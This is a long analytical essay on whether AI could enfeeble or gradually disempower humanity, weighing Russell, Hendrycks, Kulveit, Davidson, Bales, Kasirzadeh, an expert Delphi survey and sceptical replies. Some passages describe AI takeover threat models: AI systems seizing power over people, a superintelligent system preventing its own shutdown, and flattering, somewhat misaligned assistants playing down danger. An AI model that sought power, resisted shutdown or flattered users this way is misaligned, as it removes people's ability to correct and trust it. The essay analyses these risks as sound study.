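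A country would need to monitor specialist skills as well as general abilities. Literacy scores could stay high while the last few hundred people who know how to restart a national power grid retire. A government worried about enfeeblement would want to count those people, find out how many more are in training, and occasionally watch them do the job without AI.

Critch and Krueger also warn that successful safety research could make enfeeblement worse. Much of that research aims to make one AI system serve one person reliably. If it works, people will have less reason to check such systems' work and will trust them with more of their mental and physical tasks, which could weaken people's own abilities.

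### Competition and the surrender of control

Russell attributes enfeeblement mostly to convenience. In publications from 2022 onwards, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors added competition as a cause, which helps explain why people might keep relying on AI even after they understood the danger.

Hendrycks and Mazeika argued in 2022 that as AI makes the world move faster, organizations may voluntarily give up control to AI systems to keep up. People could then become economically irrelevant, and might find it difficult to get back into an industry that machines had taken over. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* developed the point in 2023 in a discussion of corporate races. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Hendrycks wrote in 2025 with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, raised the same concern in the context of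 national security, where the competitors are states.

For example, two freight companies might both use an AI system to plan routes and employ dispatchers to check the plans. One company dismisses its dispatchers, which lets it quote a price in seconds and charge slightly less, so customers move to it. The other company's managers may believe that the industry will one day regret losing people who understand routing, but if they keep paying for dispatchers, the company will go out of business and the dispatchers will lose their jobs anyway. So the managers dismiss their dispatchers too, although neither company wanted the industry to lose the skill.

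Competition does not always have this effect. A company that kept a few dispatchers might do very well on the day the routing system failed, and its insurer might give it a discount for employing them. Governments can also make every competitor pay to maintain human skills. Aviation regulators, for instance, make airlines pay for regular simulator training, and no airline loses business by complying because its rivals must pay too. The argument from competition is therefore strongest where no authority can set a common rule. Rival armed forces are the clearest case, since each may fear that the other side's machines will decide faster than its own officers can.

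In *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025), Joshua Krook applies the argument to a wider range of abilities. He expects AI to outcompete people at decision-making, creative work, caring for others and even leadership, until relying on people no longer makes sense. People could then gradually lose skills they now consider part of human nature, including critical thinking. Krook considers this slow decline in autonomy an underrated existential risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* predicts a similar loss of judgment.

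Hendrycks et al. and Krook describe a mechanism and give reasons to expect it, but neither measured how quickly any society is losing competence. Evidence about whether reliance reinforces itself comes from mathematical models and studies of particular skills.

### How much attention the risk receives

Lists of AI risks now regularly include enfeeblement. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* places it in category 5.2, "loss of human agency and autonomy", along with disempowerment. Category 5.1, "overreliance and unsafe use", covers trusting or depending on AI too much, such as becoming emotionally attached to a chatbot or using AI in a medical emergency for which it is unsuited. The repository puts both categories under human-computer interaction, which suggests a person using a product, whereas Russell and Hendrycks describe something that happens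 to a whole society.

Researchers who build AI systems have paid much less attention to the subject. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched for safety topics in technical documents that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek published between 2022 and 2025. The companies discussed discrimination, harmful content and malicious use far more than effects on users' thinking or mental health. Chalkidis and Søgaard also searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences. In 2025 they found only 10 papers out of about 18,000 on threats to cognition and mental health, and none on deskilling. The true number is probably higher, because a keyword search misses papers that use other terms or mention the problem only in the main text, but the gap is so large that better keywords are unlikely to close it.

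Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons. The law already requires companies to deal with some of the other harms. A toxic sentence is also easy to identify and count, while a person's slow loss of ability might become visible only over many conversations, if at all.

### What 272 experts thought

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest relevant survey of expert opinion. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds, so that they can change their minds without deferring to whoever is most senior. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

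The experts considered the 24 risk categories in the MIT repository. For each risk in which they had expertise, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies would carry on as they were, then assuming that they would take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. Every expert also picked the three risks that worried them most from all 24.

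Overreliance ranked 8th of the 24 risks when experts chose their top concerns, but 20th when they rated severity. To explain the difference, Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have picked risks outside their own field because those risks came to mind easily, or may have been worried about something the severity scale does not fully capture.

Loss of human agency is closer to enfeeblement as Russell describes it, and 127 of the experts said they had expertise in it. It was not among the top five risks on either list. At most 21.6% of experts chose it as a concern, since that was the share for the fifth most common choice. Its average severity, if nobody took extra precautions, was at most 3.44 out of 5. With pragmatic precautions, the experts' average estimate of the probability that it would cause a catastrophe was between 5% and 10%, since all 24 risks averaged at least 5% and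 the five that exceeded 10% did not include it.

| | Overreliance and unsafe use | Loss of human agency and autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with relevant expertise | 111 | 127 |
| Place among top concerns | 8th | outside the top five |
| Place by severity | 20th | outside the top five |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2030, with pragmatic precautions | 5–10% | 5–10% |

The 5% to 10% chance within five years is an estimate for catastrophe, not for existential enfeeblement. In this study a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to something like privacy or democracy. A single failure of an AI system that many banks relied on could cost $100 billion, and the banks could recover. The experts may also have been more worried than most of their colleagues, because some of them volunteered. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists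 tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

The severity scale, which MIT FutureTech published with the results, also has no category for lost competence. Its ten kinds of harm include injury, financial loss, environmental damage and violations of rights. Suppose a country loses the ability to run its own hospitals and power stations, but machines keep people healthy and the electricity on. An expert could give this a high score only by treating it as an attack on rights or democracy, or as an existential threat to humanity, which the scale lists under physical harm.

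The five-year horizon makes the survey a poor test of Russell's claim in any case. If a profession whose members work for 40 years and are spread evenly across all ages stopped training newcomers today, seven-eighths of its members would remain after five years and half after 20. Their skills might fade sooner through lack of practice, but many of them would remember a good deal and could teach others. An expert convinced that Russell was right could therefore predict very little harm by 2030.

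Saeri and colleagues chose a five-year horizon because it was short enough for experts to judge from visible trends and long enough for AI to change substantially. A horizon of 10 to 15 years would have added much more uncertainty. They acknowledge that people find it easier to picture a severe security failure than a severe result of gradual social change, which may have affected the ratings.

Some of the experts' comments concern a longer period. One named loss of human agency as a top concern because the best opportunities to prevent the worst outcomes might all come within the next five years, when few people would be paying attention. By the time the danger was obvious, this expert thought, society would depend too heavily on its AI systems to switch them off and find out what was wrong. Another said that overreliance "evolves silently and becomes self-reinforcing". These comments show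 that some specialists hold the view roughly as its advocates state it, but not how common it is, since Saeri and colleagues selected the published comments partly for being clear and distinctive.

### The argument in numbered premises

The advocates differ in emphasis, but most of what they believe fits into one argument:

1. AI systems will become able to do nearly all the work that now requires human competence, and to do it better or more cheaply. (Empirical.)
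2. Convenience and competition will lead most people and organizations to let them. (Empirical.)
3. Most people acquire difficult skills, and societies pass them on, because somebody needs them. When the need goes, most of the learning will stop. (Empirical.)
4. Schools, hobbies, regulation and machines that decline to help will not preserve enough competence to understand, direct or maintain civilization. (Empirical.)
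5. Once that competence has gone, people will never recover it. (Empirical.)
6. A humanity that has permanently lost this competence has also lost most of what made its future valuable, however comfortable people are. (Value.)

If all six premises are true, enfeeblement will be an existential catastrophe. To call it an existential *risk*, advocates need to show only that the five empirical ones have a real chance of all being true. Russell's wording is cautious. He said that learning "might" decay and that a lack of competence would be very hard to reverse, which is weaker than saying it would be impossible.

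Recent progress in AI has made it more plausible that machines will be able to do most skilled work. The claims about motivation are harder to judge. Many people learn because they need to earn a living, but we don't know how many would continue if they no longer had to, or how many a civilization needs. A few hundred thousand enthusiasts in the right subjects might be enough. For enfeeblement to be an existential risk, the failure to recover would also have to last an extremely long time, since a society that relearned engineering after three centuries would have gone through a long decline and then resumed its development.

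No experiment could settle the value premise. Someone might accept every prediction in the list and still think that people who are healthy, free from drudgery and fond of one another have lost nothing essential. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* argues that humanity in this condition would not be flourishing and would no longer have effective control, and that many people would consider this a permanent catastrophe. Rousse answers that people would lose the capacity to care.

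Readers who reject the claims about permanence and value can still accept Critch and Krueger's version, which needs neither.

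## The view that lost power matters more than lost skill

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, begins with institutions' need for people, rather than with people's lost abilities as Russell and Hendrycks do. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people largely because none of them could run without human labor and thought. As AI becomes a better or cheaper substitute, that need shrinks and people lose influence, even if they all stay educated and capable.

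Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two sources of human influence. People have explicit controls, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and a system that relies on people works badly if it ignores or starves them. AI could weaken both without any machine seeking power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped halfway, institutions would still need people for a great deal of work.

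### An economy, a state and a culture that need people less

Suppose a company that makes washing machines employs 4,000 people. If they strike, production stops within a day, so the managers negotiate. Once the factory runs itself, the same people still have their skills, but their strike no longer stops production. They also lose influence as customers, because they have less to spend. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) predicts that AI infrastructure will attract capital while businesses that serve people run short of it. It also predicts that governments will keep rushing relief to sectors that visibly collapse and neglect the slower decline. Workers displaced in earlier transitions eventually found new roles, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* suggests that AI could take the new roles too.

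The state's incentives change too. A government might raise $100 billion a year, $60 billion of it from taxes on wages. Suppose a $2 billion health program makes workers productive enough to raise all wages by 5%, which brings in another $3 billion in tax. Even a finance minister indifferent to the sick would approve it. If automation then cut wage tax revenue to $10 billion, the same program would bring in only $0.5 billion and lose money. The government may still pay for it out of decency or fear of the voters, but it would no longer have a financial reason to.

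*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this future with rentier states, whose governments rely mainly on income from oil or other resources. It cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, monarchies that use oil income to fund extensive public services but give citizens little say over who governs them. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one. Resource income may therefore do more to stop people from gaining political power than to take it from people who already have it.

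Culture also depends on people, though less obviously, because a belief that led its followers to stop working or eating would tend to die out with them. Tom Davidson, who criticizes much of Kulveit's argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, agrees that this constraint exists and that it would disappear once AI made human labor obsolete. For example, AI systems might write most of a country's television drama, and a streaming company might keep whatever holds viewers longest. If viewers enjoy stories in which wise machines rescue foolish officials, the company will make thousands of them, and nobody involved has to believe the message or live with its results.

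Losses in one system spread because people use each system to protect their position in the others. The former washing-machine workers might ask parliament to tax automation. But the company can now far outspend them on lobbying, the government relies on the company's taxes, and voters who have watched those dramas for years may think the workers are blocking progress. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the spiral begins with culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. As evidence, it states that recommendation algorithms have already radicalized politics and shifted elections. The only work it cites for this dates from 2014, before most of the elections people argue about.

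The same connections could also protect people. A confident electorate could tax AI companies heavily and spend some of the money on human journalism, which could then alert voters if a minister tried to cut the tax. Kulveit and colleagues have to show that the harmful influences would outweigh the protective ones. They give reasons to expect this, but no measurements.

### Power without skill and skill without power

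If Kulveit and colleagues are right, keeping people competent would not be enough to keep them in charge. British handloom weavers in the 1820s and 1830s were as skilled as ever, but power looms drove down the price of their work, and Parliament refused to set a minimum wage for them. People can also hold power without much skill. Most voters could not design a sewer, but they can vote out a council that lets sewage into the streets.

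In the comments on Kulveit's essay *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, one reader mentioned Belarus, where people protested after the supposed election of Alexander Lukashenko and had no effect on their rulers. The example shows that capable people can lack bargaining power, but it also counts slightly against Kulveit, because the Belarusian state still needed those people's labor. Another reader asked why modern economies support so many people who contribute nothing to them, and somebody answered that workers care about their relatives. That explains a good deal today, but in a fully automated economy the workers would have no more bargaining power than the relatives they support.

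Anyone who thinks skill matters more can reply that people who cannot judge a machine's advice hold power only in name. Voters who smell sewage know that the council has failed, but they need experts to discover that a pension fund will run out of money in thirty years, or that a clause in a trade law shifts money to the companies whose AI systems drafted it. They also need rival experts to catch the first ones lying. If AI systems supply all of the expertise, voters can still replace the government, but they cannot tell whether the next one would do better. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* describes a democracy that keeps holding elections for thirty years while policy becomes too technical for anyone to contest.

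This could start before AI systems work on their own. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that unaided workers will first compete with teams of people and AI. The people in those teams might sign off on work that does not reflect their values. If the teams still outcompete unaided workers because they are faster or more capable, important work will gradually reflect human values less, even though people are nominally doing it. The study sensibly distinguishes this from deference, because a patient who follows a good doctor's advice may get exactly what she wants.

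Holding power requires some skill, but only some citizens need that skill. Davidson suggests giving everyone an AI system that actively represents their political interests. This would help a great deal if it worked, but someone would still need to be able to tell whether the systems were loyal.

### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

Davidson's main objection is that the process would probably leave a small group of people very powerful. Wages would disappear, but people who own capital would still receive income from it, and AI systems could invest it for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, governments could tax these at more than 50% and give the money to people. Human owners would also still pay for culture, so companies would have to make what those owners wanted.

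The argument assumes that AI systems are aligned, meaning that they reliably pursue what the people in charge of them want. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could then ask these systems where events were heading and get truthful answers. Davidson sees no reason why such a small group would keep competing until they had all lost control. He guesses that a future in which alignment is solved but everyone is still disempowered is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He wrote the post in a couple of days and calls it very rough.

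For most people the two outcomes would feel much the same, because they would have no influence in either. The outcomes could differ a great deal in how much of humanity's potential survives. Sienicki and Sienicki use a scale of effective human agency from 0 to 1, and they acknowledge that it does not specify how influence is distributed. A world run by forty people might score fairly high. Those forty might later share their power, or they might use AI to prevent anyone from ever taking it.

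Kulveit replies that people who raise objections like these are playing a shell game. When he argues that automation will end most people's economic power, they answer that the state will redistribute the money. When he says that states will have less reason to do so, they appeal to democratic culture, and when he turns to culture, they go back to the economy or the state. He grants that each answer is reasonable on its own, but argues that all three systems weaken for the same reason, because they depend less on people, and that relying on one to make up for another puts more strain on it. Davidson's optimism about capital income, for example, assumes that the state will keep enforcing property rights for owners who contribute no work.

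Kulveit also questions whom the AI systems would be aligned to. A large company or a government will probably have built the most capable ones, and he expects these systems to serve the institution, whose nominal head may have little real control over it. In a separate exchange with Davidson, he gave the British crown as an example. Officials have collected customs in the monarch's name since about the thirteenth century, but the monarch no longer has any real say in how much they collect or what happens to the money. Another participant objected that kings did not lose their power peacefully. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and later monarchs gave way partly because they remembered what had happened to him.

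Kulveit's side lacks a detailed, step-by-step account of how a president with truthful advisers would lose power. Readers of his essay asked for such examples, and Davidson tried to write one himself. In his story, about 20 leading AI companies compete across several geopolitical blocs, and customers come to prefer flattering systems that play down the danger. People who insist on truthful systems use AI less and control a shrinking share of the economy. Davidson found the story more convincing than he had expected, though it assumes that the AI systems are somewhat misaligned. It also assumes that most people's judgment gets worse, which is close to what Russell fears.

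### How strong would the machines have to be?

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) examines a more aggressive scenario, in which AI systems seize power. It distinguishes power-to, the capacity to do things, from power-over, the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not. If one party gains illegitimate power over another, the other loses by definition, but a gain in power-to need not come at anyone's expense. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may become rich and influential while patients gain years of life. AI systems could therefore become enormously capable without taking anything from people, and anyone who predicts disempowerment has to explain why people would lose out.

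Bales considers three harms. The first is domination, in which AI systems exercise illegitimate control over people. The second is incapacitation, in which people lose the means to build good lives. The third is disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilization. This could happen even if people kept the Earth while AI systems settled the rest of the galaxy.

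The mild versions of these harms do not require much, but Bales argues that the most radical ones require extremely strong AI empowerment. At least some systems would probably need goals so broad that no amount of resources would satisfy them. To control people directly, they would also have to fall within a narrow range of ability, strong enough to overpower people but weak enough to still want human labor or fear human resistance. Force would also have to serve them better than trade, which takes fewer resources and is less likely to make people fight back. Bales considers the existing arguments for such claims speculative and the question unsettled.

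Bales's conclusion does not refute Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument does not require a seizure of power. He deliberately sets aside the possibility that AI makes the world too complex for people to understand and shape, as well as the combined effect of many systems with modest goals, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues describe. But a similar caution applies to gradual disempowerment. For people to lose nearly all their influence, machines would have to replace them in nearly every role that matters. A few thousand dockworkers can hold up a country's trade, so even if AI did 95% of the work, the people doing the rest might bargain very effectively.

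### Many small losses and one shock

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) offers a way to combine lost power with lost skill. Its accumulative hypothesis is that smaller disruptions could build up and weaken society until a further shock caused a collapse from which it could not recover. Different AI systems would cause trouble in different places, and the effects would spread and amplify one another, gradually making society worse at correcting itself. Most writers have instead pictured an AI catastrophe as one decisive event, such as a superintelligent system turning on humanity.

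Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040. It is called "the perfect storm MISTER" after the initials of its problems: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. In the scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and few new ones have appeared, partly because AI systems maintain and improve themselves. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, and after years of convincing fakes, people do not know which announcements to believe. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

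Kasirzadeh does not mention enfeeblement, but it would fit among the losses that make a society worse at correcting itself. Suppose the hospitals in one of the blacked-out countries store enough generator fuel for four days. If engineers can restart the grid by hand in two days, the hospitals keep their electricity throughout. If most of those engineers have retired without replacements and the restart takes ten days, the same attack leaves the hospitals without electricity for six. The lost skill does no visible harm before the attack. Lost political power would also make matters worse, because people who have had no say in how the grid is run may not trust the officials who ask them to ration electricity.

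Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilizations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more tightly connected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a crisis in one region can disrupt the rest. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread everywhere, but not that a collapse would be permanent, because societies recovered from it. Close connections can also bring help from outside.

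### Telling the two diagnoses apart

The best evidence would come from cases where people lose either skill or bargaining power but keep the other. Researchers could follow an occupation that AI has largely replaced but whose members are legally required to keep practising. If they pass every test of competence while employers and ministers stop listening to them, that would support Kulveit. Researchers could also study pension trustees who no longer understand their investments but keep full legal authority. If the trustees can still change what the fund does and get good results, skill matters less than Russell thinks.

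To go further, researchers could run an experiment in which they give half of a group of town councils, chosen at random, their own engineers trained to work without AI. They might then send every council an AI-written water plan with a hidden flaw that would hurt residents. If only the councils with engineers found and corrected the flaw, the others lacked competence. If the engineers found it but the water company refused to change the plan, and the council had nobody else to hire, the council lacked power.

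People worried about lost skill would fund training, regular practice without AI, and AI systems that sometimes withhold help, while those worried about lost power would try to secure income, ownership and a say in decisions. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* proposes a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI systems process, and urges governments to pass it while they still have a reason to care about their citizens. Kasirzadeh wants oversight bodies in each sector to share data on accumulating harms, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system.

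A generous income funded by a token tax would give people money but no reason to learn how anything works. Reserving jobs for people might preserve some skill and influence, but Davidson thinks keeping AI out of those jobs would be a mistake once there was strong evidence that it was deeply aligned, because it could make better decisions than people do. Public inspectors would need both the skill to find a fault without an AI system's help and the legal power to shut the system down until its owner fixes the fault.

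## The view that the scenario is implausible

Some sceptics deny that people will lose the skills that matter. They expect people to keep learning for pleasure and competition, to notice a decline and correct it, or to remain necessary because AI systems work badly without them. Other sceptics accept that many skills will disappear but deny that the loss is dangerous. They argue that people have always depended on things they cannot make themselves, and that a good tool frees the mind for other work. Proof that doctors were getting worse at reading scans without AI would challenge only the first group.

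### Writing, pencils and a toaster

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, written about 370 BC, Socrates tells a story about the Egyptian god Theuth, who invents writing and offers it to King Thamus as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus predicts that writing will instead lead people to stop exercising their memories, and that they will read a great deal without a teacher and so appear wise when they are not.

Thamus was partly right about memory. In the 1930s the American scholar Milman Parry recorded epic singers in Yugoslavia who composed very long poems as they performed. One of them, Avdo Međedović, who could not read or write, dictated a poem of more than 12,000 lines. Parry's assistant Albert Lord later argued that singers lost this ability once they began learning fixed texts from books. Very few literate people could do this today. But hardly anyone thinks that writing weakened humanity overall,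 because it preserved far more knowledge than any singer could remember. A sceptic can therefore accept everything Thamus said about memory and still see no danger.

In Leonard Read's essay "I, Pencil" (1958), the narrator, a pencil, claims that no single person on earth knows how to make one. Loggers in California and Oregon cut the cedar, miners in Ceylon dig the graphite, and neither group could do the other's work. Read, who founded an American free-market think tank, wanted to show that markets can coordinate these people without a central planner, but his example also shows how normal it is to depend on things one does not understand. In 2009 the British designer Thomas Thwaites tried to build a cheap electric toaster from raw materials he gathered himself. It took him nine months and nearly £1,200, and when plugged into the mains it worked for about five seconds before the element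 melted.

The best reply is that Read's pencil buyers depended on other people, and those people kept the knowledge. Suppose that making a pencil takes 300 separate skills and that a thousand people have each one. A typical buyer has none of these skills, but humanity has all of them. If machines take over the work and people stop training for it, the buyer knows as much as before, but humanity eventually loses all 300. Read's essay is therefore a good answer to the worry that individuals cannot make their own pencils, but it does not address a loss that happens to everyone at once.

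Sceptics can answer that the machines would hold the knowledge and could teach it, probably more patiently than a retiring worker would. The outcome would then depend on how quickly people could relearn. AI also differs from the writing that worried Thamus in Plato's Phaedrus. Socrates complains in the same dialogue that a written text cannot answer questions, so a reader who doesn't understand a passage has to work it out or ask someone. An AI system will explain the passage, apply it to the reader's problem and draft a reply. This may help readers understand more than they could alone, but it also lets them skip the work that a book left to them.

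### Tools as part of the mind

The philosopher Andy Clark argues that people have always thought partly with things outside their heads. In "The Extended Mind" (1998), he and David Chalmers compare two people who want to visit a museum in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does the same job for Otto as Inga's memory does for her, so it should count as part of his mind. If they are right, a person who relies on a tool has not necessarily become less capable, because the thinking now takes place in a system that includes the tool.

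Clark applied this to AI in "Extending Minds with Generative AI", a 2025 article in *Nature Communications*. He thinks building hybrid thinking systems is basic to human nature, and that fears of mental decline often rest on too narrow a picture of the mind. He cites research on the board game Go, in which computers surpassed the best human players in 2016. Professional players' moves became more original afterwards, and not only because they copied the computers. Seeing the machines succeed with strange moves seems to have freed players from conventional ideas about the game. Clark doesn't claim that all reliance is healthy, and he thinks people will have to become much better at judging which tools to trust, and when.

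Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, agree that writing, numbers and calculators mostly led people to reorganize mental work and specialize, rather than to decline. But they argue that AI differs because it also evaluates alternatives and recommends what to do, which earlier tools left to their users. People who hand over these tasks may lose the judgment they need to supervise the AI. Gutoreva and colleagues attribute the danger to delegating without any structure, and would require AI systems to justify their answers, signal uncertainty and draw on diverse sources.

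Otto himself decides to visit the museum, and his notebook supplies only the address. An AI assistant could also tell him which exhibition he would enjoy, whether he is well enough to go and whether he should see his sister instead. He might have a better afternoon, but if he takes such advice every day, he gets little practice in deciding what he wants. Sceptics can fairly say that he remains free to ignore the advice. Researchers can measure how often people ignore such advice and whether they do so in the right cases.

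Clark and Chalmers also gave conditions for counting a tool as part of someone's mind. Otto must have the notebook reliably to hand, and he must believe what it contains more or less automatically. These conditions work well for a notebook he filled in himself, but automatic belief would stop him from catching errors in an AI system that a company owns and updates. If the company withdraws the system, he loses the ability whether or not it counted as his. The extended mind is a good reason not to treat every use of a tool as a loss, but it doesn't ensure that the tool will stay available or keep serving its user's interests.

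### Chess after Deep Blue

In May 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. The best chess programs are now so strong that no human player could expect to win a match against one. Yet chess has not declined, which suggests that people don't learn difficult things only because somebody needs the results.

Instead it grew. Chess.com, the largest chess website, passed 100 million registered accounts in December 2022, and the following month it reported more than 10 million active members in a single day. Accounts overstate the number of people, because some players have several and many give up after a week, but 10 million in a day is a lot of chess. The best players did not get worse either. Kasparov reached his own highest rating, 2851, two years after losing to Deep Blue, and Magnus Carlsen reached 2882 in 2014. The gap is small. Under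 the rating formula, a player with a lead of 31 points should score about 54% against the other:

1 / (1 + 10^(−31/400)) ≈ 0.54.

Chess ratings compare players with their contemporaries, so they are a poor guide to whether Carlsen at his best played better than Kasparov at his. Still, they show no sign of decline, and players now use computers to study positions that earlier masters had to work out by themselves.

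People learn chess because they enjoy it, want to beat a friend or like being known as good at something. This is some evidence against Russell's view that people learn difficult things mostly because those things are useful. These other motives could survive the end of paid work, and people would have more free time to act on them.

But chess was never useful, so computers could not remove the reason for learning it. Mental arithmetic is a better test. Observatories, armies and engineering firms employed people to calculate all day until electronic computers replaced them. Some people still calculate for sport, with the same motives as people who play chess online, but the Mental Calculation World Cup, held since 2004, attracts only a few dozen contestants.

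Hobbies can also preserve practical skills. More than 700,000 Americans hold amateur radio licences, and when Hurricane Maria wrecked Puerto Rico's communications in 2017, the American Red Cross recruited amateurs to send messages from the island. Radio suits hobbyists because the equipment is affordable and a beginner can practise at home without endangering anyone. Hobbyists can't practise restarting a national power grid on a real one, because engineers have to bring power stations back one at a time, matching supply to demand at each step, and a mistake can black out everything they have just restored. Good simulators would help, and some people would surely enjoy them, but a society would also need enthusiasts for dull essential jobs such as sewage treatment.

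Unlike most work, chess also has rules that protect human skill. Tournaments forbid players from consulting a computer because the purpose is to find out which person plays better. A hospital has no such reason to forbid its surgeons from using the best available help, and patients would object if it did. Chess is therefore evidence that many people will still learn difficult things when machines do them better, but not that they will choose to learn the skills a civilization depends on.

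### Noticing the harm and correcting it

Many sceptics expect people to see a decline coming and do something about it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) reconstructs a similar argument about human extinction, that an AI system could destroy humanity only after people had passed several checkpoints, such as automating the whole economy, and that they could stop at any of these. In 2016 Eric Schmidt asked whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off, though he later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which is much less reassuring.

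Swoboda and colleagues argue that the later checkpoints would fail because a superintelligent machine would anticipate and prevent attempts to shut it down. That objection has little force against enfeeblement, which can happen with obedient machines that would step back and let people practise if asked. The sceptics' case is in this respect stronger for enfeeblement than for extinction, but it is weaker in that people need judgment to notice a decline, and judgment is one of the abilities they might be losing.

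Some corrections are already under way. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that sales of blue books, the booklets in which American students write exams by hand, had risen 80% in two years at the University of California, Berkeley's student store. Many teachers had gone back to supervised exams because AI could write take-home essays. The same month, the Swedish payments company Klarna, which had boasted that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer-service agents, said it would recruit people again because service quality had suffered. Human developers at Google still review the code that AI generates, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*.

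These cases show that institutions can respond within a few years, whereas a profession might take decades to disappear. But the problems were also easy to see. A teacher who receives thirty suspiciously polished essays quickly has strong evidence of a problem, and Klarna's customers complained. A power company that has stopped training engineers may receive no complaints for twenty years. Handwritten exams also test what students can do at the time, and cannot make them keep practising after they graduate.

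Even people who notice the problem may put themselves at a disadvantage by acting first. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) describes a study of more than 700 software firms, which found that AI coding agents greatly increased the amount of code developers produced but not the amount of software companies shipped. If human review is the bottleneck, a firm that drops it will release products sooner than a careful rival, at least until something breaks. The same problem arose in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to pause their most powerful work for six months. No laboratory joined, as Swoboda and colleagues point out. A rule that applies to everyone, like the one on simulator training for pilots, can solve this, but somebody has to pass it while people still understand why it matters.

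The economist Tyler Cowen responds to the paper by Kulveit and colleagues in *Gradual Empowerment?*, a February 2025 post on the blog Marginal Revolution. He calls it one of the smarter arguments he has seen, but doubts that humans were ever in control. A person has almost no bargaining power against a society that unites against them, he notes, yet societies hardly ever do this, except to extreme criminals, because their members don't collude enough. He sees no reason to expect more collusion among AI systems, particularly between Chinese and American ones. Since people can already copy advanced models cheaply, he expects ownership to remain spread out and predicts "checks and balances forever".

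Cowen's argument suggests that no single owner of AI could stop societies from fixing enfeeblement if they tried, though he doesn't claim that they will notice it and fix it. Decentralization would also help in a breakdown by preventing the kind of single failure that stops everything at once in Forster's story.

However, neither Russell's argument nor Kulveit's depends on collusion. The 17-year-old who decides against eight years of engineering training would make the same choice if a hundred small companies sold the AI that designs bridges. Competition between those companies would make the AI cheaper and her training look even less worthwhile. Cowen is persuasive against the fear that AI systems will unite against people, but here the harm comes from a failure to coordinate, and coordination may be harder with more independent actors.

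Cowen is surely right that nobody planned the Industrial Revolution or chose its results. But the people living through it could still repair its machinery, go on strike and teach their children a trade. Losing those abilities through dependence on AI would be a change even if humans have never controlled the course of history.

### Machines that still need people

The remaining argument is that AI may never become good enough to work without skilled people. If so, employers will keep paying for skill and people will keep acquiring it, whether or not they worry about enfeeblement.

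Some evidence that people remain involved comes from companies that develop AI, which have the best systems and strong reasons to use them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found that AI was automating some parts of AI research and development but had not significantly accelerated it as a whole. AI wrote more than 75% of Google's production code by then, but Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese survey of self-improving AI, reports that only 11.9% of pull requests (proposed code changes) involved very little human interaction. The rest still needed a person to steer or contribute.

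The contrast between the two figures helps the sceptics. Machines can write most of the code while people are still needed to decide what to build, spot a bad approach and fix what goes wrong. An experiment from the same month, reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), also supports them. It tested whether AI agents could independently discover a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This was an early result based on one human discovery, so it is better evidence about the gap in October 2026 than about research in general.

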